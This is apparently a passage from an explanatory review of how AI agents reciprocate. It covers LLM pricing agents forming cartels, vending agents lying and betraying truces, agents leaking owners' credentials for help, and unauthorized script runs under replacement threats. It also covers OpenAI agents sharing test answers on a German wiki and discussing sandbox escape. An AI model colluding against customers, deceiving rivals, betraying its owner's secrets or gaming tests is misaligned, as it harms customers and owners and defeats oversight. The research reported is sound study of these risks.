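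Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, given a long enough record and a high enough chance of another round. The scores differ because some mechanisms require more of the agents. Under repetition, an agent has to cooperate first and trust its partner to respond. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice within a single round, so an agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will do. A group often needs only one agent that can write such a contract.

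Mediation did slightly worse than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating could not hurt them. The gap between mechanisms therefore depends on which models are playing. In a simulated population where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the score reached at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism.

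Contracts and mediation also restore cooperation without reciprocity. An agent that has signed the contract above cooperates because it would lose a point by defecting, and it would do the same with a partner that had treated it badly.

### What changing partners did

Replacing a fixed partner with a new one each round cut the average score from 0.59 to 0.32, and the fuller record reduced it further. The agents punished defection, defecting at least 80 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward cooperation, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A separate model that classified the agents' explanations occasionally found reciprocity in them when partners stayed the same, but never when partners changed.

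In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the agents' score also fell as another round became more likely, from 0.54 at a 70 per cent chance to 0.41 at 80 per cent and 0.32 at 90 per cent. A calculating player should instead cooperate more as that chance rises. With only three runs of each version, some of this trend may be noise.

These results are much worse than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose reasoning models helped 69 to 100 per cent of the time once they could gossip. Their game was easier in several ways. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in this prisoner's dilemma, and every agent in a group ran the same model. The gossip also used words such as "selfish", whereas the agents in *CoopEval* had to work out a partner's character from nested lists of moves and points.

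### Agents trained to argue for cooperation

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed a few of the players instead of using a mechanism to change the game. Two teams of five agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The members of each team speak in turn, then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate with the other team.

To make a "seed" agent, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They then trained the smaller Qwen3-14B on the examples that appealed to the common good, leaving out any that relied on retaliation. The seed therefore cooperates unconditionally and has been trained to persuade others to cooperate.

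Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 per cent. The seed's own vote explains only part of the increase. When the seed could announce its vote but not explain it, cooperation in the mixed team fell to 38 per cent.

Some of the effect lasted after the seeds were removed. Once teams with three seeds had settled into cooperation, the researchers replaced the seeds with untrained agents, and cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent. The remaining agents could still see the previous round's result, so they may have been repeating what had worked without having adopted a norm. The influence also carried over to a public goods game, where untrained agents contributed about a quarter more with four seeds than with none. One seed trained to argue for defection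 had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation in a team of Llama agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

In one of the study's simulations, 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. They meet in pairs and agree on trades, but either agent can then break the agreement. When every agent in the population was trained, they completed trades in 91.5 per cent of encounters, compared with 21.6 per cent when none was. Both populations were told to exploit others. The result shows that the training still works in a different game and under a hostile prompt, but not that cooperation spreads.

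Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with untrained ones that had neutral instructions. The table shows the percentage of encounters that ended in a completed trade.

| Share of trained agents | Trained with untrained | Untrained with untrained | Untrained with untrained, late in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 76.1 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

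Untrained agents traded well with trained ones, but trade among themselves barely improved until half the population had been trained. The improvement in the last row could partly reflect which agents survived, since those that failed to trade tended to starve. A seed that addresses its whole team before a vote has far more influence than one that meets the others in pairs.

### People whose partners may use AI

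People also behave differently when AI is involved. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested a weaker form of involvement, where other people still made every decision but might have asked an AI for advice.

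Participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool played one round of a public goods game for real money, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid 0.4 coins to every member of the group, and each token kept paid one coin to its owner. The main comparison was between two sets of participants who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that the ban applied to everybody, and the other knew that not everyone in their group was banned.

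The first set contributed 9.53 tokens on average and the second 7.39, which is 22 per cent less. The paper gives 29 per cent, apparently because it uses the lower number as the base. Participants also felt more distant from group members who might use AI, and thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

Atella-Suri and Kube also asked what each participant would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. The share of conditional cooperators changed little. The possibility of AI advice therefore seems to have made people less generous when they had to decide without knowing what the others would do, but no less willing to match others' contributions.

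In a repeated game, players can observe how others behave instead of guessing. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a repeated public goods game with a bot and found that cooperation depended on how group members behaved, not on whether the bot was labeled human or AI.

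## Cartels: mutual restraint at the customer's expense

Two shops on the same street can both earn more if neither undercuts the other, but their customers pay higher prices. The shops can do this without signing anything or even speaking. Each keeps its price high as long as the other does, and expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is direct reciprocity between sellers, because a shop that keeps its price high gives up customers it could have taken from its rival.

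Sellers form a cartel when they hold back in this way to share the profit that a single seller would earn. Some cartels rest on an explicit agreement and others only on each seller's expectation of how the rest would respond.

### When a price cut does not pay

Suppose two shops sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Let M be the monopoly profit, the most a single seller could earn per period. If both shops charge the monopoly price, each earns M/2. A shop that cuts its price by a cent wins all the customers and earns almost M for one period. The other shop then competes as hard as it can, and neither makes a profit again.

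Let d be the value today of one unit received a period later, as in the gossip experiments. Holding the price is worth

M/2 + d × M/2 + d² × M/2 + … = (M/2)/(1 − d)

and cutting it is worth M. Holding is at least as good when

(M/2)/(1 − d) ≥ M, or d ≥ 1/2

With a monopoly profit of 100 and d = 0.8, holding the price is worth 250 and cutting it 100. At d = 0.3, holding is worth only about 71, so the shop cuts. At one half, both are worth 100. (This is the c/b condition again, with M/2 as the cost of restraint and M as the benefit.)

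A cartel is harder to sustain when it has more sellers or when they forgive price cuts. With n sellers, each gets only M/n from restraint, so d must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. Forgiveness weakens the threat that deters cutting. If the two shops return to the monopoly price after two periods of competition, d must be at least 0.62. If they return after one, cutting always pays if the shops value the future even slightly less than the present.

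### Pricing agents built on GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language model agents would price like this without any suggestion that they should. Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 periods. Before setting each price, an agent read its unit cost, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their rival was also a program.

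The two products differed slightly, so the firm with the lower price won many customers but not all. With a unit cost of 1, the researchers' demand formula gives the following profits per period. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price.

| Prices | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
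| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for d is lower here, about 0.4, because a price cut does not win every customer.

The main runs used GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The first included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second included an invitation to try risky or aggressive options and a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper with no thought of fixing prices could write either one. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The first produced much higher prices than the second, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly maximum.

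The agents' notes suggested that one reason they kept prices high was to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results.

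This is good evidence that concern about a price war can raise an agent's price. But the effect was small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so most of the high pricing in these runs must have other causes or come from concerns the agents did not write down.

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level.

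### Would anyone punish a price cut?

High prices alone are not evidence of reciprocity, because an agent may start high and stay there whatever its rival does. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in the recorded prices and found that agents with the first prompt matched about 10 per cent of a change in the rival's price one period later, while agents with the second prompt matched about 2 per cent.

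They interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but a firm with no interest in punishing a rival would also respond to its lower price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in the same market a firm that cares only about its current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. By that standard, the GPT-4 agents' responses look weak.

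Tran and Yu tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other firm's next price with its price in the original. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period. The two versions shared the same random draws as far as the software allowed, so any differences came mainly from the cut.

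Of nine prompted models, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching a 10 per cent cut in full. It still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues reported a stronger result for the same model, but the eight sessions here were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end. Several other models changed their relative prices when the researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten. A seller responding to its rival would have no reason to do that, so these models were probably anchoring on the numbers in the prompt.

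The clearest evidence comes from Tran and Yu, who trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. They trained separate versions against different rivals, then paired each version with a copy of itself.

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Profit (competitive = 1) | Share of a 10% cut that the rival followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.13 | 0% |
| Trained against its own copies | 1.05 | 0% |
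| Trained against tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0% |
| Trained against a frequent cheater | 1.49 | 100% |

The untrained model's prices were high only because they started high. It charged far more than a monopolist would, lost most of its customers, and did not respond to its rival. The last two versions earned almost the same profit for different reasons. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned never to cut its price, because cuts bring retaliation, but it had not learned to retaliate. When two copies of it competed, either could have gained by cutting its price by 10 per cent, but neither did. The model trained against a cheater had learned to play tit-for-tat itself by copying its rival's last price.

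A fear of price wars can therefore influence an agent even if its rival would never start one. This may also be true of the GPT-4 agents, since inserting a fear of price wars raised their prices, but they retaliated only slightly themselves. What agents write is again a poor guide to whether they retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and the open-weight models in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

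Even the copying model enforced high prices only weakly. Its copies both held high prices and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The copies would follow a price rise as readily as a cut, but eight periods after a single forced cut, about three quarters of the reduction remained because each firm was copying the other's low price. Tit-for-tat players have the same problem after an accidental defection.

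### Sellers who can write to each other

Messages let agents propose a cartel explicitly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

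Anthropic calls both cases collusion and attributes them partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so identical prices could arise without any agent rewarding or punishing another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents likewise settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. The pricing experiment did not include a forced price cut, so its results cannot be used to distinguish reciprocity from similarity.

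Agents can also agree to act together without enforcing the agreement. Tran and Yu let agents running Qwen3-8B send one message per period in a simulated financial market. About 80 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, but no agent threatened anyone, and none responded when another deviated.

Vending-Bench Arena, built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates competing vending machines at one location. Each run usually has four agents, which start with $500 each, order stock from suppliers, set their own prices and watch one another's. They can also send one another emails, money or goods. Each is scored on its own profit over a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably,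 which neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

In one email, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor running Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It said two other operators were already discussing the idea, and it offered to share its supplier contacts. The offer of contacts resembles an opening gift to a rival whose restraint the sender wanted.

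Li and colleagues used another language model to label the emails, with checks against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. False claims were the most common kind. After an agent received a misaligned email, its odds of sending one back were 1.65 times as high. If the usual chance were 12.6 per cent, that would raise it to about 19 per cent.

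The researchers call this pattern reciprocal, but the label covers both returning harm for harm, as when an agent answers a threat with a threat, and returning help for help, as when it accepts a price-fixing offer. The figures are also observational. Low stock raised the odds almost as much (1.58 times), so a shortage that put two agents under pressure at the same time could produce some of the same pattern.

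### The one-cent betrayal

In a later Arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would soon sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine. Under the agreement, each seller gets 30 of them and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. By charging one cent less per bottle, Sol could serve all 90 and earn 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 until the others reacted. Sol had created an expectation of mutual restraint and then profited from the agents that honoured it. Gouldner thought the norm of reciprocity makes this abuse of trust possible.

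Opus 5 broke more truces than Sol did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT and one for Kimi. It is unclear how often each model betrayed its partners, because these counts don't include how many truces each one joined. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Any retaliation it met did not stop it from winning, though breaking truces may not be why it won.

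### Did training produce the cartels?

Earlier Claude models formed cartels, lied and threatened rivals in the Arena. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to make the model resist hostile agents. Anthropic left out both kinds when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours "disappeared".

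Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs no longer found deception or power-seeking. Price-fixing may be harder to remove because an agent can accept a minimum price without lying to or threatening anyone. It only has to agree to a plan that benefits both sellers.

The change did not carry over to the next model Andon Labs compared. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed reports that Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten.

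The comparison between Claude versions is also uncontrolled, because successive models differ in more than the training that Anthropic removed. A controlled experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they received the business and resistance training, and would force price cuts on both. This would show whether the training makes agents quicker to propose cartels, better at enforcing them, or both.

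### Written rules and enforced rules

Forbidding collusion in the prompt is easier than retraining a model. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with enforcement in a Cournot market, where two firms choose how much of several products to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Earlier work had shown that language model agents in this market tend to divide it, each specialising in some products and leaving the rest to the other. They raise prices by restricting output rather than by setting prices directly.

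The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, spreading the runs over six pairings of models:

1. No rules beyond the ordinary incentives of the market.
2. A written "constitution" in the prompt that prohibited collusion.
3. A public set of rules with penalties and ways to regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of coordination in the market results, and another applied the penalties.

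Without rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. Enforcement reduced severe collusion to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 per cent) and lowered the average score on the researchers' collusion scale from 3.1 to 1.8. The program never altered the agents' decisions, so the agents must have changed their behaviour in response to the penalties or the public rules.

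The prohibition's weak effect fits what happened in the Arena, where collusion was profitable. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products anyway.

Like contracts in *CoopEval*, enforcement worked by changing which choice had the highest payoff. But the enforcement program and the collusion scale both relied on the structure of the market, so the scale might also have missed any subtler arrangement that the program missed.

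### Where cooperation becomes collusion

Some people argue that collusion is just cooperation that someone dislikes. Two firms that avoid undercutting each other face the same kind of dilemma as two neighbours who lend each other tools, and patience and the threat of retaliation sustain cooperation in both cases. Developers also train agents to coordinate on large tasks, which teaches them many of the skills a cartel needs. On this view, nothing in the agents' behaviour marks it as collusion, and telling agents not to collude only means telling them not to cooperate when we would rather they didn't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work that treats the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

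Unlike neighbours sharing a ladder, a cartel harms other people, its customers, and their loss can be measured. In Fish and colleagues' market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per period, while customers lose about 39 by the standard measure of consumer benefit for that demand formula. If the agents are subject to a rule, breaking it is a second sign of collusion, and anyone can check for that without asking who dislikes the result.

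Li and colleagues' classification shows that cooperation and collusion can be told apart in practice. Two vending agents that pool their orders to reach a supplier's minimum are cooperating, which the researchers count as neutral. If the same two agents agree on what to charge customers, they are colluding. An agent that raises its price on its own initiative is not colluding. All three cases may involve the same agents and the same habit of returning favours.

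Neither a harm test nor a rule test is enough alone. Every successful price cut harms a rival seller, yet we consider it competition, so a harm test requires first deciding whose losses count. A rule test can miss harm entirely. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach agents that keep prices high without one, even if customers pay just as much as they would under a signed deal. These difficulties make some cases disputable, but the distinction is not just a matter of taste. Market rules protect customers from sellers and generally do not protect sellers from one another, and this priority is fixed before anyone knows which firm will complain.

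Some people use secrecy as the test for collusion, which would exclude Anthropic's agents because they matched prices on a public board. Tran and Yu propose a stricter test, under which high prices count as collusion only if someone would punish a price cut. By that definition, the two Qwen copies that had learned to fear retaliation but did not retaliate were not a cartel, although their customers paid the same as those of the pair that did. The difference matters most for choosing a remedy. Hiding agents' prices from their rivals could weaken a cartel that depends on matching cuts, but it would do little about two agents that charge twice their cost out of habit.

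## Help offered in exchange for secrets

Customers pay for the favours that sellers in a cartel do one another. When someone trades favours while acting on another's behalf, the person they represent may pay instead. For example, a purchasing manager may accept lunch from a supplier and then use the firm's money to buy the supplier's inferior product.

### Small gifts at a client's expense

In *You Owe Me* (2017), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt studied this situation in the laboratory. One participant chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client, and a producer could first give that participant a small gift. The gift contained no information about the product, and the participant's pay did not depend on the choice. The gifts still shifted choices strongly towards the giver's product, especially when a third party bore the cost.

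Participants returned the favour even though they knew that the giver wanted to influence them. They also reacted strongly against producers who could have given a gift but did not. Two common safeguards, disclosing gifts and limiting their size, did little to reduce the effect.

These results are hard to explain if people care only about how much everyone earns. A small gift hardly changes anyone's earnings, and the client's loss should count against choosing the giver's product. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that a gift leads the recipient to give more weight to the giver's interests relative to the client's.

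A buyer that returns a favour in this way also gives up little of its own. Suppose a gift worth 1 persuades a buyer to choose a product worth 8 to the client over one worth 10. The client loses 2, while the buyer loses nothing and keeps the gift. Such favours are therefore easy to obtain, but they are weaker evidence of reciprocity than favours that require the buyer to give something up.

### A credential for a fix

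Coding agents, which write and run software, often hold credentials, the passwords and keys to their owners' accounts. In November 2026, Grant Fleming of AE Studio, an AI alignment research and engineering company, described an experiment with such agents in *AI agents give up their secrets under the influence of swarms*. The agents had a problem to fix and instructions to keep a credential secret. They could get the same fix from an ordinary online question board or from another board where members asked for something in return.

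Agents leaked the credential in 1 of 43 runs (2 per cent) with the ordinary board and in about 27 of 181 runs (15 per cent) with the exchange board. If the boards made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur between 1 and 2 per cent of the time.

The size of the effect is much less certain. With one leak in 43 runs, the true rate on the ordinary board could plausibly be as high as 12 per cent, and a second leak would have doubled the observed rate. Repeated runs of one scenario are also weaker evidence than the same number of different scenarios, because an odd phrase in the prompt can affect every run. Fleming's results come from a two-day hackathon, which left little time to vary the task or the wording.

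The models differed considerably. One refused to give up the credential in all fifty of its runs. A model with a true leak rate of 15 per cent would refuse fifty times in a row only about three times in 10,000, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Fifty refusals are still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 6 per cent, which would matter to a company running thousands of agents. TechRadar's summary of the study described the models that gave up keys as cheap.

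Differences between models also complicate the comparison between boards. Suppose one model never leaks and another leaks in 20 per cent of runs on either board. If most runs on the ordinary board used the first model and most runs on the exchange board used the second, the exchange board would show a higher leak rate even though the board itself had no effect. Comparing the boards separately for each model would avoid this.

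The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio itself founded, supported the experiment. An outside group should repeat it before anyone relies on the percentages, though this connection is no reason to reject the result.

### Favour, bargain or answer

The exchange board differed from the ordinary one in at least two ways. Its members proposed an exchange, and they asked the agent for something. The extra leaks therefore have three possible explanations.

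An agent may have treated the help as a debt to repay, which would be close to the obligation to return gifts that Mauss described. It may instead have traded the credential for the fix it wanted. Or it may simply have answered a question, as language models are extensively trained to do. An agent that gives its credential to anyone who asks would look safe on a board where nobody asks for it.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing when the help arrives and whether there is any help at all.

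| What board members do | If agents return favours | If agents bargain | If agents answer any request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the credential but offer nothing | Few leaks | Few leaks | Many leaks |
| Give the fix first, then ask for the credential | Many leaks | Few leaks | Many leaks |
| Withhold the fix until they have the credential | Few leaks | Many leaks | Many leaks |

The most important missing control is a request for the secret with no help offered in return. The agent in this condition should be able to find the fix elsewhere, for example in the software's manual, so that it isn't under more pressure than agents in the other conditions. If it leaks the secret about as often as agents on the exchange board do, the offer of help has not increased leaking.

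If the request alone produces few leaks, the timing of a leak can show whether an agent is returning a favour or trading a secret for help. An agent that already has the fix and knows it will never use the board again gains nothing by revealing a secret, so a leak at that point would suggest a sense of obligation. If the agent expected to use the board again, it might reveal the secret to keep the members helpful.

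Another test would give agents a harmless way to repay the board, such as answering another member's programming question. An agent that wants to return the favour could then do so without betraying its owner, so leaks should fall. An agent that is bargaining for the fix would still have to hand over the credential if the board insisted on it. If some agents do respond to obligation, offering them a harmless way to repay could also become a practical safeguard.

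Press coverage of the experiment fits a bargain better than the repayment of a favour. TechRadar's page title describes agents leaking access tokens (a kind of credential) "to finish stalled tasks", which suggests that the agents gave up the tokens in exchange for help with their work. The Register's headline, which AE Studio lists among its press coverage, refers to agents being offered the chance to team up. Such an offer could work through loyalty to the group, even if the agents had no favour to repay. Both descriptions are brief, and neither can replace a control condition.

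Pressure to finish the task may also have contributed. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed. A threat is not a favour, so reciprocity cannot explain this increase. Running a script differs from revealing a credential, but an agent that takes more risks when it has more to lose by failing might do both. Repeating the board experiment with an easy task and a difficult one would show how much of the leaking depends on the agent being stuck.

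### Disclosure when nobody offers anything

Agents also reveal private information when nobody has offered them help. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network modelled on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The simulation covered 25 days and included 2,533 agents in 124 communities. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, and could read, post, reply, vote and keep notes.

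Each agent's prompt included an invented profile of its human user, with about 97 details on subjects such as health, money and work. Another model, GPT-5 nano, compared every post and reply with the profile given to the agent that wrote it, and marked those that revealed private information in an unsuitable setting.

By the end of the run, about 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies, or roughly 2 per cent, had leaked something. Details of the user's general identity leaked most often, followed by employment, schedules and mental health. Priyanshu and colleagues point out that the total grew steadily throughout the run, but this does not show that agents became less careful, because a constant rate of leaks would produce the same steady growth.

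The researchers also found that a reply leaked 12.8 per cent of the time when it followed a leaking reply, compared with 1.6 per cent after a clean one. They call this social contagion and compare it with conformity and reciprocity among people. Someone who hears a personal story often tells one back, which could count as returning a confidence.

The subject of the conversation could produce much of the same pattern. More than 16 per cent of items leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2 per cent in technical communities. Suppose that agents ignore one another completely, and that 5.3 per cent of replies appear in communities where 16 per cent leak, while the rest appear where 1 per cent leak. The overall rate is then 1.8 per cent, the same as in the simulation. A leaking reply is a sign that the conversation is probably in one of the more personal communities, so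 the chance that the next reply leaks is

(0.053 × 0.16² + 0.947 × 0.01²) / 0.018 ≈ 8 per cent

After a clean reply, the chance of a leak is about 1.7 per cent. Subject matter alone would therefore make leaks almost five times as likely after another leak. The actual ratio was eight, so agents may also have influenced one another, but testing this requires comparing replies within each community, and preferably within similar threads.

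### One agent on a frozen network

Priyanshu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They froze the network and let one agent at a time browse it and write on it. They added popular posts in which fictitious agents casually revealed details about their users, varying the number from none to one in every community. Seven models from OpenAI and Google each completed 1,000 runs, with up to 50 actions per run.

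Half of the runs included an instruction not to disclose private information. The paper gives the number of leaking posts and replies for three of the models:

| Model | No privacy instruction | Privacy instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |

GPT-5 leaked almost as much as GPT-4o without the instruction but less than a quarter as much with it. It may therefore have leaked largely because it had not been told that the information was off limits. The instruction prevented only a small share of the other two models' leaks. This test is closer to Fleming's experiment than the live network is, because his agents were also explicitly told to keep a secret.

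For most models, the leak rate rose as the agent took more actions. By 50 actions, several models had rates of around 50 to 60 per cent, while stronger ones stayed around 20 to 30 per cent. Longer exposure to other agents' posts could explain the rise, but the agent may also have been continuing the pattern of its earlier posts, as models seemed to do with their own moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an extreme case, an agent told to withhold private details leaked some in 27 of its 29 posts and replies.

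The paper's best-known comparison is between OpenAI models' leak rates of 19.95 per cent in single-turn tests and 45.3 per cent over many turns. It is weaker than it sounds because the lower rate comes from a separate benchmark, CIMemories, with different tasks. Only about 2 per cent of items leaked when thousands of agents interacted freely, so the higher rate appears to come from the frozen network, where the agent was alone and some posts had been planted to encourage disclosure. A fairer test of whether longer interaction causes more leaks would give the same agents the same private profiles and ask them to write one post or many.

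The automatic judge may also have flagged harmless remarks, and Priyanshu and colleagues describe their counts as an upper bound. Revealing a user's job title in an introduction is much less serious than revealing a working credential, which gives the recipient immediate access to an account.

Nobody on the frozen network could do the agent a favour, make a deal with it or reply to its posts, so it could not have leaked secrets in exchange for help. It might still have responded to another agent's disclosure with one of its own. Comparing the version with no planted posts to the version with one in every community would show whether seeing disclosures makes agents disclose more. To test for reciprocity, the experimenter would also need to vary who reads the agent's reply. An agent that is reciprocating should reveal more to the agent that confided in it than to a stranger in the same conversation,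 whereas one that is copying the local style should reveal the same amount to both.

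## Unrequested help: shared answers in 2026 and regard for other models

Agents sometimes help one another without being told to or offered a deal. A large case came to light in September 2026, when independent researchers found thousands of messages that AI agents had left on a little-used website.

### Answers on a German wiki

The site was DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that agents left some 18,000 posts there. The agents were working on timed, multi-round tasks that required them to look things up on the web. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the task included no instruction to collaborate.

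Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first collections of links to 24 May. A moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, more than one a minute. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. That is about five posts per name. The agents chose the names themselves, so one agent may have used several. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can type such a name, but Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters revealed it.

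The agents gave one another answers, links and advice. Willison infers from the messages that they did so because a ready answer let another agent finish within the time limit. The answers were for a test, so this was also collusion.

The German wiki was probably not the only site the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes how other OpenAI agents risked their own scores in July to help a group cheat on a test.

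### Could a giver expect anything back?

An agent that posted an answer could not predict who would read it or whether it would ever meet the reader. It might still get help in return. The tasks had several rounds, so an agent that gave an answer in the first round might need one in the third, and at the busiest time new posts appeared every minute.

Anyone can read a public page, including agents that never post to it. If posting an answer takes an agent 5 seconds and finding one saves it 60, an agent that posts one answer and finds another gains 55 seconds, while an agent that only reads gains 60. This is a public goods game in which the contributor gets nothing back from its own contribution, so the incentive to free-ride is even stronger than in the laboratory versions. The agents also could not easily build reputations, because a reader that had never posted left no record, and any agent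 could change its name.

OpenAI published a made-up message that it describes as highly representative of what its agents wrote to one another in training. The sender gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Since the sender can no longer withhold its own answer, the message is closer to the opening gift in a kula exchange than to a trade. The giver in a kula exchange depends on the recipient's sense of obligation.

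The wiki's records could show whether such gifts led agents to reciprocate. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database. If so, agents whose requests were answered should have later posted more answers than those whose requests were not. Remaining time could bias this comparison, because an agent with more time left could both wait for a reply and write more posts. Comparing agents that asked at the same stage of their tasks would reduce this problem.

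### What training may have taught the agents

Reciprocity is one of several explanations for the sharing. The agents may instead have learned to help during training that rewarded the whole team, obeyed other agents as they would an orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task and directs others), or imitated people.

| Explanation | Who receives help | What changes the amount of help |
|---|---|---|
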